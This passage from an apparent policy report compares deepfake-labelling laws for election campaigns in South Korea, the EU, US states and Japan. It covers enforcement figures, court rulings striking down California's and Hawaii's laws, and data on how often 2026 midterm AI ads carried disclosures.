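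The threat of seven years in prison evidently did not stop people from posting thousands of fakes, though the figures don't measure how many others it deterred. The figures also depend on how hard officials looked. Since December 2025 the commission has had a 440-member team for false information and defamation, and it uses a detection program called Aegis because many fakes now look real.

Hardly anyone faced prosecution. By 20 May the commission had made two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings, or about one such action for every 250 deletion requests.

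One of the complaints concerned Park Seong-jin, who wanted to be mayor of a district in Ulsan. He had posted a fake news report in which an AI-made anchor announced that *TIME* magazine had picked him to lead the district. The commission complained to the police on 9 February, and he withdrew two weeks later. The complaint was about false information, and the 90-day ban didn't begin until 5 March. Japan could probably also prosecute a similar video under its offence of publishing falsehoods about a candidate's background or endorsements.

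Most of the material is harder to trace to a campaign. In May, thousands of people saw an AI-generated picture of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, a candidate in a parliamentary by-election. It showed him from behind, wearing a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket and carrying shopping through a market. Cho's campaign denied any involvement. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask them why they interfere with posts made "out of fan support". Officials also have trouble finding fakes in group chats on KakaoTalk, the Korean counterpart of LINE.

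These figures do not show whether the fine for a missing label works, because they combine two periods with different rules. During the 90 days, the commission asks for even labelled fakes to be taken down, while in the earlier period a label would have made the post lawful.

### The European Union's year-round duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers deepfakes on any subject, with no special rule for campaign videos. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Article 50 also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

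The Act requires the "deployer", the person or organisation using the AI system, to disclose a deepfake, but it does not cover personal, non-professional use. A party that makes a realistic picture of a ruined shopping street must label it in both Europe and Japan. A voter who makes the same picture at home and posts it to attack the mayor must label it in Japan but probably not in Europe. People who only share someone else's deepfake also seem to have no duty under Article 50, though they do in Japan. The European approach spares people who share a fake in good faith, but it does little about unlabelled copies that are already circulating.

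European deployers must label the content clearly, no later than when a viewer is first exposed to it. A label in the last second of a two-minute video would not comply. The Japanese text does not specify whether such a label would be acceptable.

Satire still needs a disclosure in Europe, but a lighter one. If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, its maker must disclose the AI content in a way that does not hamper people's enjoyment of the work. A comedian might put a note beside a video instead of over the picture. The word "evidently" may exclude deadpan satire, but comedians in Europe at least have a written rule to rely on, which those in Japan do not.

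The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, but the duty to disclose deepfakes began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Article 50 also requires companies that make generative AI tools to mark their output in a form that software can read. The amendment gave companies whose tools were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Japan's 2026 law does not require toolmakers to mark their output.

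National authorities can impose the fines, which legislators clearly designed with companies in mind. After only four months, nobody seems to have counted labelled and unlabelled campaign videos in Europe, or fined anyone for an unlabelled one. The EU fined X under a different law, so that fine doesn't show how Article 50 is being enforced.

### American state laws

The United States has no federal labelling rule for AI in political advertisements. In July 2026, Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, which would create one. He said the bill would be a priority if his party won back the House, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads*.

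Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that thirty US states require some kind of disclaimer on AI-generated political advertisements. Most of the state laws apply only when an advertisement shows a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. Many apply only in the 60 or 90 days before the vote, and many require an intention to harm a candidate, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. The intent requirement excludes most fakes that flatter a candidate. Supporters of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, made AI videos promoting him, including one that showed him as Batman.

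Japan's labelling rule is broader than some American laws on images but probably narrower on sound. Critics accused Representative Jasmine Crockett of using AI to enlarge the crowd at the end of an advertisement. If she did, a law about fake speech or conduct would probably not apply, but the Japanese rule would require a label online. Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, used AI to strengthen the voice of a supporter whose vocal cords had been damaged by cancer. Hawaii's law had rules for audio, but the Japanese rule probably does not cover it.

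Texas has no general disclosure rule. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a bill to create one stalled in the state Senate. The state bans deepfakes meant to influence an election, but only in the 30 days before the vote. In March, Republicans published an advertisement in which an AI double of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, read out his real posts. According to PolitiFact, advertisements like this came too early for the ban to apply. The Japanese rule has a similar gap before the official notice.

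Oregon's 2024 law is the closest comparison with Japan's realism test. It requires campaigns to disclose AI content that "a reasonable person would believe" shows a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct. The first cases arose in 2026, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026). Jonathan Lockwood, who was seeking the Republican nomination for Congress, posted an unlabelled video of the governor, with glowing red eyes, and a congresswoman, with claws, tormenting children in a satanic ritual. Lockwood denied breaking the law and noted that it exempts satire and parody.

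The ritual should be exempt in Japan too, since nobody could mistake it for real footage. Another of his posts is harder to classify. It appeared to show rioters in black swarming supporters of President Trump in Portland, where there has been real street violence. A realistic scene like that would need a label in Japanese campaign material, but an anonymous crowd may not meet Oregon's test, which is about real individuals.

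Oregon's other investigation concerns a county candidate who may have used AI-made images of herself. The case resembles that of the Amagasaki posters, except that Oregon can ask a judge to impose a fine.

### Why judges struck down two of the laws

Any American labelling law has to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects even many deliberate falsehoods. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down a California law against "materially deceptive" election content in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The law allowed satirical deepfakes and candidates' deepfakes of themselves if they carried a disclaimer. Almost anyone who received unlawful content could sue, including over a repost.

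Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But because the law restricted speech based on its subject, the state had to prove that no less restrictive measure would work, and he found that it had not. Candidates could already sue for defamation, the state could limit the law to lies about when and where to vote, and fact-checks or notes from other users could counter many fakes. He also found that the law was too vague and that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not flattering ones.

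In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii, Shanlyn Park, struck down that state's Act 191 for similar reasons (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The Act required a disclaimer on realistic fakes in election advertisements from February of each election year until the general election. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. A first violation could bring a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail, according to The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet that welcomed the ruling. Judge Park wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke", and she thought that voter education and replies to false content were workable alternatives. She also objected that speakers had to guess whether a post created a "risk" of changing votes, which gave officials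 room to pursue opinions they disliked.

Viewers would be more likely to notice Hawaii's label than a small Japanese one, but it intrudes more on the speaker's message. An effective label is therefore harder for a state to defend in an American court.

The Japanese duty avoids some of the faults the two judges found. It treats flattering and hostile fakes alike, does not require anyone to estimate a risk to votes, and gives recipients no right to sue. An American judge would probably still apply the strict test, because the duty covers only speech about candidates. Japanese courts have been far more willing to accept limits on campaigning, so these rulings are a poor guide to how they would decide. The American judges' reasoning about satire is more useful, because a Japanese legislator could accept it without accepting the First Amendment.

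Minnesota's election deepfake law is still in force, but no court has upheld it on free speech grounds. It makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes within 90 days of an election without the consent of the person shown. It applies only to people who know or reasonably should know that the material is a deepfake, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The Japanese duty lacks that protection for people who share a fake by mistake. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Minnesota law because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). A judge also rejected X's early attempt to block the law because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld (2025),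 in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*.

### Labels in the 2026 midterms

The best compliance figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American election advertising. Through 11 October 2026, it identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, on which sponsors had spent more than $137 million. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the videos had no disclosure.

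The real share of unlabelled AI advertisements was probably higher. The researchers found some AI advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), but an unlabelled one entered the list only if a journalist, a tracking company or the project's own staff spotted the AI. The labelled share also fell as the list grew, from 31 per cent of 164 advertisements in early September to 27 per cent of 220. This means that only about nine of the 56 additions had a label.

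But an advertisement without a label isn't necessarily a violation, and nobody seems to have published how many of the 220 were subject to a disclosure law. The closest figures are for the September list, which Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, compared with a register of state laws for the Japan Today report *AI ads are popular in 2026 midterms*. In states with rules on AI in campaigns, 29 per cent of the advertisements had a disclosure, against 32 per cent in states without such rules.

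The three-point difference is not meaningful by itself, because it would amount to only two or three advertisements if the 164 had split evenly between the two groups. Ridout also warned that some advertisements in the first group were not covered by their state's law. Tennessee's law, for example, covers only deepfakes that impersonate candidates, and some states may have passed their laws after an advertisement had run. Most state laws also do not cover AI used in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake.

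Still, if the laws had covered only a third of the advertisements in those states and campaigns had labelled every one of these, about 55 per cent of the total would have had labels. This assumes that campaigns labelled the other two thirds as often as advertisers did in states without rules. The actual figure was 29 per cent, which suggests that the laws covered very few of the advertisements or that many campaigns ignored them.

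New York law requires disclosure of AI use, but at least one campaign may not have complied. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a video in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and embarrass themselves. Small text identifies who paid for the video but does not mention AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

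### Have penalties produced labels?

There is no good evidence from the United States or South Korea that penalties have increased labelling. The American comparison shows no increase in labels where the law requires them, and the Korean figures don't measure labelling. Few people have yet paid a penalty, so it is too early to conclude that penalties can't work.

Enforcement in Oregon was slow as well as rare. A Democratic candidate for a different seat complained about Lockwood's videos on 15 May. He lost his primary that month, and the investigation was still open in July. The maximum fine of $10,000 is small compared with campaign spending. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 on each of the 220 videos, although a few expensive ones may account for much of that. A large campaign may therefore treat a possible fine after the election as part of the advertisement's cost.

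Campaigns also have a reason to hide their use of AI from voters. Greenwood reported a survey by the foundation of the political consultants' trade body, in which 95 per cent of likely voters found it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Eighty-four per cent objected even to an AI voice that sounded like the campaign's own candidate.

The more encouraging figure for Japan is the 32 per cent who added a disclosure in states that did not require one. This surprised Ridout, who thought campaigns were still working out the norms and that much depended on the consultant or firm that made the advertisement. Japanese parties and production companies could develop a similar habit of disclosure without the threat of a fine.

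However, most of the American videos were paid advertisements from named sponsors with lawyers and budgets. In Japan, the labelling duty will mostly apply to unpaid posts, many of them by volunteers or anonymous accounts. Many volunteers will never have heard of the rule. The American figures are therefore a better guide to official party accounts than to other accounts in Japan.

South Korea is the better comparison for supporters' posts. Like Japan, it has a detailed election law, and much of its AI material spreads through social media and private chats. But unlike Japan's election commissions, South Korea's has the task of searching for fakes and asking for their removal during the campaign, without waiting for a conviction. This work accounts for almost all of the recorded enforcement in 2026.
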